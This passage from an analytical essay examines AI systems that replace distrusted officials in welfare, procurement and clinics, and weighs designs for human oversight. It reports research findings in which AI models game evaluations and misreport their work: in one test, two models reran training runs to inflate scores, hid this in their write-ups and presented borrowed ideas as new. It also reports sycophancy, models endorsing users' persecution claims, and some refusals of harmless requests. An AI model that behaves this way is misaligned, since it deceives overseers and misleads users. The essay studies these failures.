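Installing the software did not achieve this on its own. At first, clinicians often finished a visit without resolving a red alert. Penda then had respected colleagues promote the tool, tracked how each clinician used it, and recognised those who used it well. The share of visits that ended with a red alert fell from 35–40% to about 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts. It stayed near 40% among clinicians for whom the software generated alerts but did not show them.

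OpenAI staff helped write the paper and the company supplied the model, so it had an interest in a good result. There was no statistically significant difference between the two groups in how many patients said they felt better afterwards. The graders worked from written records, so clinicians might have looked more careful than they were if the tool had prompted them to write fuller notes.

Unlike the two governments, however, the study measured how often people made mistakes without the AI, in the same clinics and over the same months. A fall in total mistakes could still hide some new ones, if clinicians corrected many of their own but adopted a few of the model's.

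### Where the discretion went

| | Diella | Samagra Vedika | AI Consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure that justified it | Bribery and favouritism in tenders | Corrupt officials and false claims | Overstretched clinicians |
| What it decides | No tenders so far | Whether records disqualify a family | Which notes need a second look |
| Who can contest the result | Bidders, but responsibility is unclear | Families, who must disprove the match | The clinician, during the visit |
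| How errors came to light | No tender decisions to check | An activist, reporters and a court order | Physicians graded the records |
| Human baseline | Competition measured, rigging not | Only the detection of false claims | Measured alongside the AI |

Telangana wanted to take discretion away from officials, but much of it passed to whoever decided how similar two records must be before the system treats them as one person. In the invented example, a stricter rule might wrongly tag 1% of the deserving families, so 9 would lose their rations instead of 45. But it might catch only 70 of the undeserving families instead of 90. Choosing between these rules is a political decision, even if an engineer makes it by changing a setting, because it means deciding whether catching 20 more undeserving families justifies denying rations to 36 more deserving ones.

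The people who make that choice have a reason to prefer the looser rule. David Nolan, a researcher at Amnesty International, told the investigation that a state has to justify the cost of such a system by finding enough fraud, which encourages it to tolerate more wrongful exclusions. Posidex advertises the system as a way to save state governments money.

Clerks also gained influence. A misspelt name in the vehicle register can now affect a family's food rations, though the clerk who typed it may have nothing to do with welfare. A local official who can no longer sell ration cards might instead sell corrections to records. There is no evidence that this happened in Telangana, but an audit of the algorithm alone would miss it.

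Outsiders could not see how anyone was using this power. The state refused to release the source code because Posidex had "rights over" it. Amnesty International tried for about a year to audit the system but gave up because it couldn't access the software. The old officials were opaque too, as Ranjan said, but a family could at least go and argue with one. Masood says local officials now often can't explain a refusal.

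In Albania, discretion over tenders would move to whoever builds Diella, the procurement system, and supplies its data. Kayser-Bril argues that a system nobody can audit would make collusion safer, because a government could favour certain bidders by altering the code or training data without leaving a trace. The government says Diella's decisions will be auditable, but it hasn't yet explained how Diella will oversee tenders.

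The system could favour the wrong firms even if nobody tampers with it. At the meeting of the European Movement in Albania, Brojka warned that a model trained on records of past tenders may keep favouring the same companies. If officials rigged many of those tenders, the model would learn to treat the firms that won them as good suppliers. Albania's procurement records are also incomplete and only partly digitised.

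Someone who controls the scoring software could influence every tender, while a corrupt procurement officer can rig only those he handles. But one program is easier to inspect than hundreds of officers. Whether centralising the decision reduces corruption depends on whether an independent body can inspect the program, and neither Albania nor Telangana had arranged this when it announced or introduced its system.

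Penda left almost all discretion with its clinicians, who made the final decision and could compare the AI's alerts with the patient in front of them. Its managers could reasonably do this because they wanted to help their staff, not to prevent them from taking bribes. A government that thinks its officials are corrupt can't simply copy this arrangement, since it would leave the final decision with the people it distrusts.

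### Why the errors lasted

The Indian borrowers who blamed themselves when an app refused them show how public deference can let errors go uncorrected. Bismillah Bee, however, worked with a charity to find the car's registration number and identify its owner, then took the evidence to the authorities. Her problem was that officials put more weight on the algorithm than on her.

Agreeing with the system was easier because officials had to produce reasons and evidence only when they disagreed with it. A visit to Bee's home would have taken time, and it was the family who bore the consequences of leaving the error uncorrected. The state could also count each cancelled card as money saved.

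Distrust of officials may have made it even harder to overrule the system. The government had introduced Samagra Vedika because it suspected officials of approving people who didn't qualify. An honest official who restored a card against the algorithm's advice would have looked like the corrupt ones it was meant to stop. The investigation doesn't report whether officials feared this, though it would have been reasonable to. If they did, distrust would have increased reliance on AI in a way that the experiments on citizens' preferences can't detect, because the officials would have been relying on it to avoid suspicion.

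Penda's incentives worked differently, because its managers noticed when clinicians ignored a red alert, and this pushed the clinicians to reconsider the case. Too much of this pressure could also cause overreliance, if clinicians began changing correct treatments just to clear the alert. But Penda's clinicians could draw on their training and the patient's own account to resist a bad suggestion, and they didn't have to prove their honesty to anyone.

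Telangana's records don't rule out public deference to the computer. Nobody applied for verification of around 1.4 million of the cancelled cards, even after the Supreme Court's order. Many of those families were probably ineligible, and others may have moved away or never heard about the order, but some may have assumed that the computer was right. Reporters and lawyers mostly meet people who challenged their cancellations, so finding out how many gave up would mean visiting a random sample of the families who never applied.

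## What goes wrong when the trusted system is imperfectly aligned

Bismillah Bee could at least prove that Samagra Vedika was wrong about the car. Chatbots have flaws that leave less evidence. They may agree with a user who is mistaken, give worse answers in languages that their training data barely covers, or describe their own work as better than it is. Poor answers in a language such as Hausa mostly reflect a lack of skill, but the other two flaws are failures of alignment, because a model can become more capable and still flatter users and exaggerate its work.

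### How a worse adviser can still catch errors

Someone who trusts a human as well as the AI can notice when the two disagree. Suppose a farmer asks yes-or-no questions about subsidies. A chatbot is wrong 10% of the time and the local agricultural officer 20% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will both be wrong on only 2% of questions. If the farmer takes every disagreement to someone who can settle it, he ends up with 2% wrong answers instead of 10%, even though the officer is less accurate than the chatbot. (They will disagree on 26% of questions, so this takes some effort.)

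If the farmer stops asking the officer, or sides with the chatbot whenever they differ, he accepts all of the chatbot's errors. This does him more harm the more often the chatbot is wrong. In this example, the officer would have exposed the chatbot's errors on 8% of questions, and on 24% if the chatbot were wrong 30% of the time. An officer who tailors his answers to bribes is a much poorer check, so a farmer who knows only corrupt officers loses little by ignoring them. He loses more if his experience with corrupt officers leads him to ignore an honest one.

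He can still compare the chatbot's answers with his own judgement, unless the chatbot is only repeating his judgement back to him.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 11 leading models, using 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong. When the models took a clear side, they endorsed the poster's behaviour 51% of the time on average.

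The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version were afterwards about 25% more convinced that they were right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends, than those whose chatbot didn't flatter them. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined conflicts.

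Flattery swayed participants about equally whether they thought a reply came from an AI or a person, but it had more effect on those who saw the adviser as objective. This matters for the substitution account. An AI appeals to people who face corrupt officials partly because it seems to have no interests of its own, and that belief may also make its flattery more convincing. The evidence is only suggestive, since Cheng and colleagues measured how objective the adviser seemed but didn't vary it. Some participants may have called a reply objective because it took their side.

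A woman who suspects that the land registry has altered her title might ask a chatbot whether she is right. A sycophantic chatbot will tend to say yes. If the registry really does cheat people, that answer will often be correct, and she will come to trust a system that would have agreed with her even if she had been wrong.

A second large experiment is more reassuring. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people each faced ten decisions from a set of 30, which included forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an ordinary AI model, chatted with one prompted to be more sycophantic, or had no chat.

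The ordinary model was also sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But it moved people away from their initial leanings and narrowed the gap between the two sides by 0.22 standard deviations. On tasks with a correct answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Extra sycophancy weakened the moderating effect, but even the more sycophantic model did not leave people further apart than having no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected the ordinary model to drive people further apart.

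Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a franker one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering chatbot with no chatbot. A flattering chatbot can therefore give worse advice than a franker one and still leave people better off than they would be with no advice. People with no honest official to ask are closer to the second comparison. The subject of the advice also matters. A model can add useful facts to a decision about investments, but in a quarrel it has only the user's account of the facts, and a complaint about an official is more like a quarrel.

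People's taste for flattery may also depend on the subject. Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants considered the more sycophantic model less useful and enjoyed it less. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) studied repeated conversations about personal dilemmas and found that a majority chose sycophantic AI over more balanced versions. They chose it because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because of the quality of its advice. These conversations also changed how participants approached friends and family. If the same thing happens with professional advice, someone who starts using a chatbot to avoid a bad official may later consult honest people less often too.

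### Languages and places with little training data

Sycophancy seems to be worse in some languages. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested six fairly small open models in 38 languages. It paired each prompt with one reply that endorsed the user's view and one that disagreed or refused, and recorded which reply the model rated as more likely. Models favoured the agreeable reply 11 to 36 percentage points more often in five languages with little training data, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in languages with plenty. The gap was about as large for dangerous topics, such as drug use, as for harmless ones.

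Two of the models had almost no such gap in a middle group of languages that includes Hindi and Tamil. Shah and colleagues attribute this to training aimed at those languages, so developers can probably fix the problem where they choose to. The test measured which of two prepared replies a model preferred, but a model might write something quite different on its own. Larger models may also do better than the ones tested.

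The strongest current models are still much less accurate about some countries than others. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 questions about official statistics, such as the fertility rate, for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. It tested each question in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Yorùbá, Igbo and Hausa to separate poor command of the language from missing knowledge of the country.

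The country a question was about affected accuracy more than the language it was asked in. In English, the models averaged about 50% on the British and American questions and 20% on the Nigerian ones. The three best models scored 66–79% on the British and American questions, but none scored above 31% on the Nigerian ones in any language. Asking about Nigeria in Yorùbá instead of English lowered the average by 9 points, to 11%. A Nigerian who switches from Yorùbá to English will therefore get better answers, but about four in five answers will still be wrong.

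When Afolabi and colleagues tested their best model on all 54 African countries, it correctly answered 96% of questions about culture and 98% of those about politics, but only 26% of those about statistics. This gap could mislead a careful user. If she tests the model on her country's festivals and politicians, which she already knows about, its good answers may convince her to trust it on figures she can't check.

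These scores don't show how often a chatbot misleads Nigerians in practice. Few people need to know the national fertility rate, and a chatbot that searches official websites would probably do better. 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers come from a single survey report, so a model that had learned that report would score far higher.

Wrong medical advice is more dangerous. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) put 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis to six models in English and Hausa. Five were small models that a clinic could run offline on its own computer. The sixth was a frontier model, one of the most capable available, which needs an internet connection. In one question, a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks whether he can stop his treatment. He shouldn't, because treatment takes six months and stopping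 early can make the disease resistant to drugs.

Two Hausa speakers graded the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines, from 2 for a correct answer to −1 for a harmful one.

| | Average score, English | Average score, Hausa | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models | 1.57 | −0.03 | 5% | 38% |
| Frontier model | 2.00 | 1.75 | 0% | 0% |

The graders disagreed about whether a garbled or evasive reply to an emergency counts as harmful. After the researchers settled on a rule, the 38% fell to 25%. The study is also small, with only 128 answers. But the difference between the small models and the frontier model is too large for the graders' disagreement to explain. Two people in the same town may both say they trust "AI" for medical advice, even though one has a good connection and gets sound answers while the other uses a model whose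 answers are often harmful.

Users will notice some of these failures. One model answered many Hausa questions in Swahili, and another often gave no answer. Oladimeji and colleagues worry more about answers that are fluent, confident and wrong, because the people who ask usually can't tell that these answers are wrong.

Developers may miss such errors too, because they often use one AI model to grade another. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, describes government-led tests of more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages. Automated graders differed materially from human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. A model's safety results in one language are also a poor guide to its safety in another. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) gave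 models the same prompts in 12 South Asian languages and found that the safety verdicts agreed across languages in only 12.8% of cases. Some models refused harmless requests in certain languages, while others gave unsafe replies.

### Overstated results

A user who hears that an answer is certain has less reason to check it. The clearest recent case of exaggeration comes from *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI on a test of AI models as researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen.

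Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain once the evaluators allowed for its slower training, and Fable achieved no real gain. Both models reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method look good. For example, if a useless method scores 60 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the best of ten runs will score about 63.

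The models' records show they recognised that the reruns would inflate the scores. Fable described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left them out. Both models also presented borrowed ideas as new.

The evaluators caught this because they had the models' working records and knew what a good result looked like. Someone who asks a chatbot whether she qualifies for a pension has no such records and doesn't know what the right answer looks like. But the test pushed the models to beat a score, so it can't show how often chatbots exaggerate when they give ordinary advice. The test is more relevant to a ministry that asks an AI agent to report on how well the ministry's benefits system works. The ministry would need someone who can repeat the analysis.

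### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for related problems in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from about a week in December 2025. They counted conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning the exchange could leave a user with false beliefs, replace her moral judgement with the AI's, or lead her to hand over decisions that should reflect her own values. Automated classifiers rated this potential in each conversation from none to severe.

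Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic, which published the study, about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each type. Sharma and colleagues estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

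The risk depended heavily on the topic. It was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those about health and 3% of those about law and government, compared with under 1% of those about software. People with bad clinics and courts are likely to bring their health and legal questions to chatbots.

Claude might have distorted beliefs most often through flattery, and next most often by giving exact answers to questions that nobody could answer exactly. In some of the worst cases, users said that government agencies or criminal networks were persecuting them, and Claude told them they were right. In a country whose police do follow activists, some of these claims would be true, and a classifier that reads only the conversation would struggle to tell which.

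Users tended to like these exchanges. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on the AI's moral judgements or scripts, and often regretted it. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave above-average ratings. User satisfaction is therefore a poor way to detect this kind of error, and training a model to maximise it might make the problem worse.

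The study also found that about a quarter of conversations showing moderate or severe dependence on Claude involved people whose human support had collapsed, because it was absent, estranged or rejected. Most of the others had some support but found it lacking. This fits the idea that people rely on AI when humans fail them, but the study concerned personal support rather than public institutions and can't show whether the lack of support came before the dependence.

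These rates are rough. The classifiers' ratings were within one severity level of human ratings over 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The classifiers also rated each conversation separately, so they would miss a user who acted on bad advice and never came back to say so. People who use Claude may also differ from people who use other chatbots.

### A thousand officials and one model

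When a government uses one model for everyone, it matters who suffers from the errors as well as how many there are. Suppose that 100,000 people are entitled to a benefit. A thousand officials each wrongly refuse 20% of applicants, at random and independently of each other. A model wrongly refuses only 5%, but always the same people, say those whose surnames the state's records spell in several ways. Anyone refused by an official can apply again to a different one. (All the numbers are invented.)

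| Still without the benefit | A thousand officials | One model |
|---|---|---|
| After the first application | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| After the second | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| After the third | 800 | 5,000 |
| After the fourth | 160 | 5,000 |

At first the model makes a quarter as many errors as the officials, but after one round of fresh applications it does worse. People with unusual surnames used to have an 80% chance of success each time they applied and now have no chance, while everyone else goes from an 80% chance to certain success.

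Going to another district doesn't help her if it uses the same model. If the bank and the hospital use it too, she can be refused a loan and a place on a waiting list, as well as the benefit, because of one fault in her records. Asking a different company's model might help, but every model Afolabi and colleagues tested was weak on Nigerian statistics, so a second model may have the same gaps.

The table favours the officials by assuming that everyone keeps applying, even though each attempt costs a bus fare and perhaps a day's wages. If a fifth of those refused gave up each time, the officials would leave about 4,800 people without the benefit, almost as many as the model would. If half gave up, the officials would leave about 11,100 without it. Most of Telangana's cancelled cards never led to an application for verification, so the model may well be better where people are poor and offices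 are far away.

Concentrated errors are also easy to overlook. An auditor who checked 100 random decisions would find about five mistakes by the model and 20 by the officials, and would probably recommend the model. If the auditor checked 100 people with unusual surnames instead, the model would be wrong about all of them. But once somebody finds the fault, one repair could help all 5,000 people, while correcting a thousand careless officials would take years.

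### When a flawed system is better than a bad office

The officials in that example are careless but fair. Officials in a predatory office might refuse the 20,000 people who can't afford a bribe every time they apply. Applying again would then be as useless as it is with the model, and the model would leave 15,000 fewer people without the benefit. If a government withheld the model for a year to fix the surname problem, 15,000 more people would go without the benefit that year, and they wouldn't appear in any record of AI errors.

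This is a strong argument, and some of the evidence supports it. The clinicians in Nairobi made fewer mistakes with an imperfect model than without one, and the participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment became more accurate after talking to a flatterer. A mother who lives a day's journey from a doctor would be much better off with the frontier model that answered well in Hausa than with no advice. But having no answer may be safer than using a small model when a quarter or more of its medical answers are harmful.

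The average error rate isn't enough to tell whether the model is fairer. If the 5,000 people it refuses couldn't pay the bribe before, they are no worse off. If they used to pay and get the benefit, the government has taken away their only way of getting it. In that case critics are right to object, even though 20,000 others gain, unless those 5,000 can prove who they are some other way.

Control of the system matters at least as much. A 5% error rate describes the model only as it was when tested. Suppose the predatory office could later change it so that it wrongly refused 40% of people. If the chance of this is p, the expected error rate is 5% × (1 − p) + 40% × p, which reaches the officials' 20% when p is about 43%. So the model can still be the better choice despite a substantial risk of tampering, as long as somebody would notice. If outsiders can't inspect the system, probably nobody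 will, and people who chose the machine because they thought it couldn't cheat them may be slow to suspect it. Users who trust a chatbot but not the company behind it run a similar risk.

The case for deployment is therefore strongest when an independent body has compared the model with the existing office for each affected group, can see every change to the model, and can trace errors to their cause. It is weakest when the distrusted office controls the model and keeps the only records of its mistakes. A low error rate in English, or in a richer country, doesn't change this, because a model can do well in English and fail in the language its users speak, as Oladimeji and colleagues found.

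Whether people can refuse to use the system also matters. A farmer who asks a chatbot to explain subsidy rules can still ask the agricultural officer. But if a model decides who receives the subsidy, the officer no longer can, and honest officers occasionally help people whose records are wrong. A government could preserve that option by running the old office alongside the model for a year or two. This would also show which made worse errors, a comparison it couldn't make if it closed the office as soon as the model arrived.

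## Human oversight where the overseers are distrusted

An agricultural officer who can overrule a model can help a farmer whose records are wrong, but he can also demand a bribe for doing so. Most rules for the safe use of AI require a human reviewer because a second look should catch some of the machine's mistakes, but this assumes the reviewer is honest. People who have mostly dealt with corrupt officers may expect a reviewer to make things worse, and some of the people Kapania and colleagues interviewed in India saw human review as interference.

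Whether they are right depends partly on what the reviewer can change. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a benefit and 800 of them are entitled to it. A model gets 10% of each group wrong. An honest reviewer who rechecks every refusal approves 60% of the people wrongly refused and 5% of those rightly refused. A corrupt reviewer approves anyone who pays him, and a quarter of applicants can afford to.

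| | Entitled people refused | Other people approved |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 80 | 20 |
| Honest reviewer of refusals | 32 | 29 |
| Corrupt reviewer of refusals | 60 | 65 |
| Corrupt reviewer of every decision | 600 | 50 |

A corrupt reviewer who sees only refusals raises the total number of mistakes from 100 to 125, but most of the cost falls on the public budget. He also gets the benefit to 20 entitled people who would otherwise go without, although they have to pay him. He does far more harm if he can also block people the model has approved, because then everyone needs his signature. Someone used to that kind of office has good reason to want no reviewer at all.

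A government could therefore limit the damage by letting officials overturn refusals but not approvals. This wouldn't suit some decisions, such as public tenders, where an approval obtained by bribery takes the contract away from an honest bidder.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, which include some that help decide who gets public benefits. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

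When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. In these areas, one official may have a lot of power over people who can't easily complain.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays to technical standards and to the national bodies that will supervise compliance. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product-safety law. Older systems are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A ministry that installs a benefits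 system in the summer of 2027 could therefore run it for three years before Article 14 applies.

Making reviewers aware of automation bias may not achieve much. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the duty to raise awareness is hard to enforce and falls on developers, although the system's design and the setting where people use it also cause the bias. For example, a clerk who has to review 200 files by the evening may approve every one despite knowing about automation bias.

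Article 14 also has no provision for a clerk who takes bribes. His power to reverse the system's output makes him useful as a safeguard, but it also lets him take money to change a decision.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have requirements for human involvement that are similar to Europe's but less specific. It also warns that traditional compliance tests can't easily establish whether oversight is effective. An inspector can confirm that a reviewer exists and has an override button, but neither fact shows that she uses it well.

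### Whether reviewers can catch the errors

The best-known criticism of these rules is Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasized officials' discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what any of these policies require.

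An agency can get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve". But officials given real discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged facial-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. When judges in several parts of the United States overruled risk-assessment algorithms, they frequently did so to detain people whom the algorithm had recommended releasing. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explanations of an algorithm's output, which policymakers hope will make review meaningful, can lead people to trust its wrong recommendations more.

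A careful reviewer can make a system's decisions worse. Suppose she corrects 60% of the system's errors but also overturns 10% of its correct decisions. If the system is wrong 30% of the time, she reduces the error rate to 19%. If it is wrong only 10% of the time, she raises the error rate to 13%, because there are far more correct decisions for her to overturn. To avoid this, she would have to overrule the system less readily as it improved. Green points out that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check it.

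His other objection is that a human reviewer makes a bad system easier to defend. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial-recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system and the police chief both blamed the officers. The chief called it "sloppy" investigative work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Blaming the reviewer may work even better where the public already distrusts officials, since people will readily believe a minister who blames a software fault on a corrupt clerk.

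Green also mentions evidence in favor of human oversight. In an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child neglect overrode many of an algorithm's errors. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) responds to critics that operators have caught machines' errors in other cases too, and that the research is mixed overall. It therefore examines the conditions under which oversight works.

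A judge may also properly consider things that a risk score leaves out, so some overrides that look like mistakes may be deliberate choices. This doesn't account for the racial differences, though.

Much of Green's evidence also concerns statistical tools that produce a score or a match. A chatbot can explain its answer in plain language, which seems to give a reviewer more to check. But *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper about delegating work to AI agents, cites research showing that a model's stated reasoning can omit what drove its answer. A reviewer may therefore find the reasoning sound without having checked what produced the answer.

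I think Green is right that legally requiring a human reviewer offers little protection by itself. But the evidence doesn't rule out effective human review, so each arrangement needs its own test. Green proposes a similar approach, which he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that it improves officials' decisions and that the planned form of human review works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan.

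This would have exposed the weakness of many systems before they hurt anyone, but it assumes the state can test a system fairly and publish an embarrassing result. A ministry that wants a system for bad reasons can commission a favourable report, and public approval means little if the ministry controls the approval process.

### What people want from a reviewer

Most people seem to want a human involved. In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) asked participants to rate the fairness of ways to deploy police, admit pupils to schools and match refugees with towns. A human made the decision alone, an algorithm made it alone, or the two worked together. In one joint version the human treated the algorithm's prediction as extra information, and in the other the human usually followed it. Participants didn't know how any case turned out.

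People thought the decision was fairest when the human used the algorithm's prediction as extra information, and least fair when the algorithm decided alone. Beliefs about accuracy explained part of the difference. They rated the other two procedures about the same, so they didn't seem to care much whether a human did all the work or mostly followed a machine.

The pattern was similar in all three areas, but participants thought less of human decisions in policing than in the other two. This resembles the results on traffic cameras, where some people preferred a machine to an officer they had reason to suspect. In this study, however, suspicion seems to have made human judgement less appealing without leading participants to prefer the algorithm.

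In a much larger survey, *Why do citizens support algorithmic government?*, Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues (2024) asked more directly about escaping officials' prejudices. They gave 17,000 people in 16 mostly rich countries eight possible reasons for governments to use algorithms, including "to make sure decisions are not influenced by officials' biases". Overall, 55.6% of respondents supported more than half of the reasons.

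People on the left tended to support reasons based on fairness, while people on the right preferred those based on efficiency. Respondents with populist attitudes supported the fairness reasons less, which fits König's finding about German populists. Low-income respondents also supported algorithmic government less, although they often depend most on officials' decisions.

People can support a reason for using an algorithm and still want a human official involved. In a 2019 European survey that Sidhu and colleagues cite, 64% of respondents preferred humans to make decisions about them, even if algorithms might be objective, and only 16% preferred algorithms.

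A British experiment tested how people react when they learn what could go wrong with automated government. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, analysed answers from 1,198 people who read three short descriptions, one each about tax, welfare and bail. Some descriptions had humans doing the work, and others had AI doing routine parts of it with clear benefits. The rest described the same benefits but added one of three problems:

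- Assessability: outsiders can't see how the AI reaches its decisions.
- Dependency: the state loses the staff and skills it would need to do without the AI.
- Contestability: people can't properly challenge the AI's decisions.

Reading only about the benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also strengthened the feeling that people were losing control over government decisions, from 4.14 to about 4.5 on a seven-point scale. Adding any of the three problems raised that feeling to around 5.4 and reduced trust below its level in the human version. Between 66% and 71% of those who read about a problem wanted the state to use less AI.

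Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success". A government gives AI some routine work, the work gets done faster, and people are pleased. The government then extends the system and lets go of the clerks who used to do the job. People notice only later that nobody can explain or change a decision, and by then the old office no longer exists. Telangana's local officials often can't explain why the computer refused someone, so they may already be close to this point.

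Participants read everything in a few minutes, so the experiment shows how they reacted to warnings rather than to the process itself. They read no comparable warning about humans, and a paragraph about clerks who lose files and take bribes might have lowered trust just as much. An AI that nobody can challenge takes away less where nobody can challenge an official's decision anyway. No version described an appeal that worked, so the results can't show whether adding one would restore people's sense of control.

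### Fear of blame

Even an honest reviewer may hesitate to overrule a machine if she expects to suffer for it. Legal scholars have worried about a judge who releases a defendant despite a high risk score. If the defendant commits another crime, the score will be on record as a warning she ignored. Following the score looks safer because she can cite it to defend her decision if things go badly.

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested whether the American public would blame her more. Participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. The judge had decided either alone or after advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and had followed or rejected any advice given.

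The algorithm did not reduce the blame placed on the judge. In the first two samples, with 2,765 people in total, following its advice slightly increased the blame compared with deciding alone, by 9% of the scale, and rejecting it increased the blame by about 6%. The difference between following and rejecting the advice was not statistically significant, and neither increase was significant in a third sample of about 1,400 people.

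Officials may act as though they will be blamed less for a bad decision if they followed a recommendation. Ozer and colleagues cite a study of bail in Kentucky, in which a lenient recommendation made judges about 50% more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. Its author suggests that judges expect some of the blame to fall on the recommendation. They could be wrong about the public, or they could be thinking of other people, such as a superior or a newspaper editor.

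An official in a corrupt system may worry more about appearing to have taken a bribe. The judge in the experiment had made an honest mistake, and nobody suggested that the driver had bribed her, so the experiment didn't measure how much blame that suspicion would bring.

People with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about a third more for rejecting the algorithm's advice than people with the least trust did. This result suggests that a public sceptical of experts may be more forgiving of officials who overrule a machine, as long as it doesn't suspect them of taking money.

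### Oversight that does not depend on one honest official

A government that distrusts its reviewers can arrange oversight so that no single reviewer has too much influence. The main ways of doing this all need some institutional capacity, and they fail in different ways without it.

| Arrangement | Capacity it needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Logged overrides | Records that officials can't edit, and an outsider who reads them | Officials invent reasons, or stop overruling |
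| Two independent reviewers | Enough trained staff, chosen at random from different offices | The second signs whatever the first has signed, or shares the bribe |
| Outside audit | A legal right to see the software and data, and money the office can't cut off | The office refuses access or picks a friendly auditor |
| Random rechecking | Inspectors who can establish the facts, often by visiting | Inspectors compare the decision with the same faulty database |
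| Appeal to a separate body | Notice, reasons, free help and power to correct decisions quickly | Only confident or well-connected people appeal |
| Published error rates | An independent count, and a press free to report it | The office publishes whichever figure flatters it |

Logging is cheap, but a badly designed log can make overreliance worse. Allegheny County requires staff to justify an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. This discourages overrides made for bribes, but it also discourages honest ones, as Telangana's similar rule may have done. A government could make the burden more even by also asking officials for reasons in a random share of the cases where they agree with the system. Reviewers can then use the log to identify officials who overrule the system far more often than colleagues with similar files, or who never do.

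A second reviewer makes bribery harder, but may also make errors harder to correct. Suppose each reviewer would recognise 60% of the model's errors if honest, and each independently has a 30% chance of accepting a bribe.

| Who must agree to an override | Errors corrected if all are honest | Chance that bribing everyone works |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60% | 30% |
| Both of two reviewers | 36% | 9% |
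| Two of three reviewers | 65% | 22% |

Requiring two signatures therefore suits decisions where a bought override would do great harm, such as a large contract. It would leave too many errors uncorrected in decisions about food rations, where the main danger is that a family entitled to food goes hungry. A panel of three allows slightly fewer bought overrides and corrects slightly more errors than one reviewer, but it needs three times the staff. If the reviewers share an office and a boss, their honesty won't be independent, and the chance of a successful bribe could stay near 30% however many of them sign.

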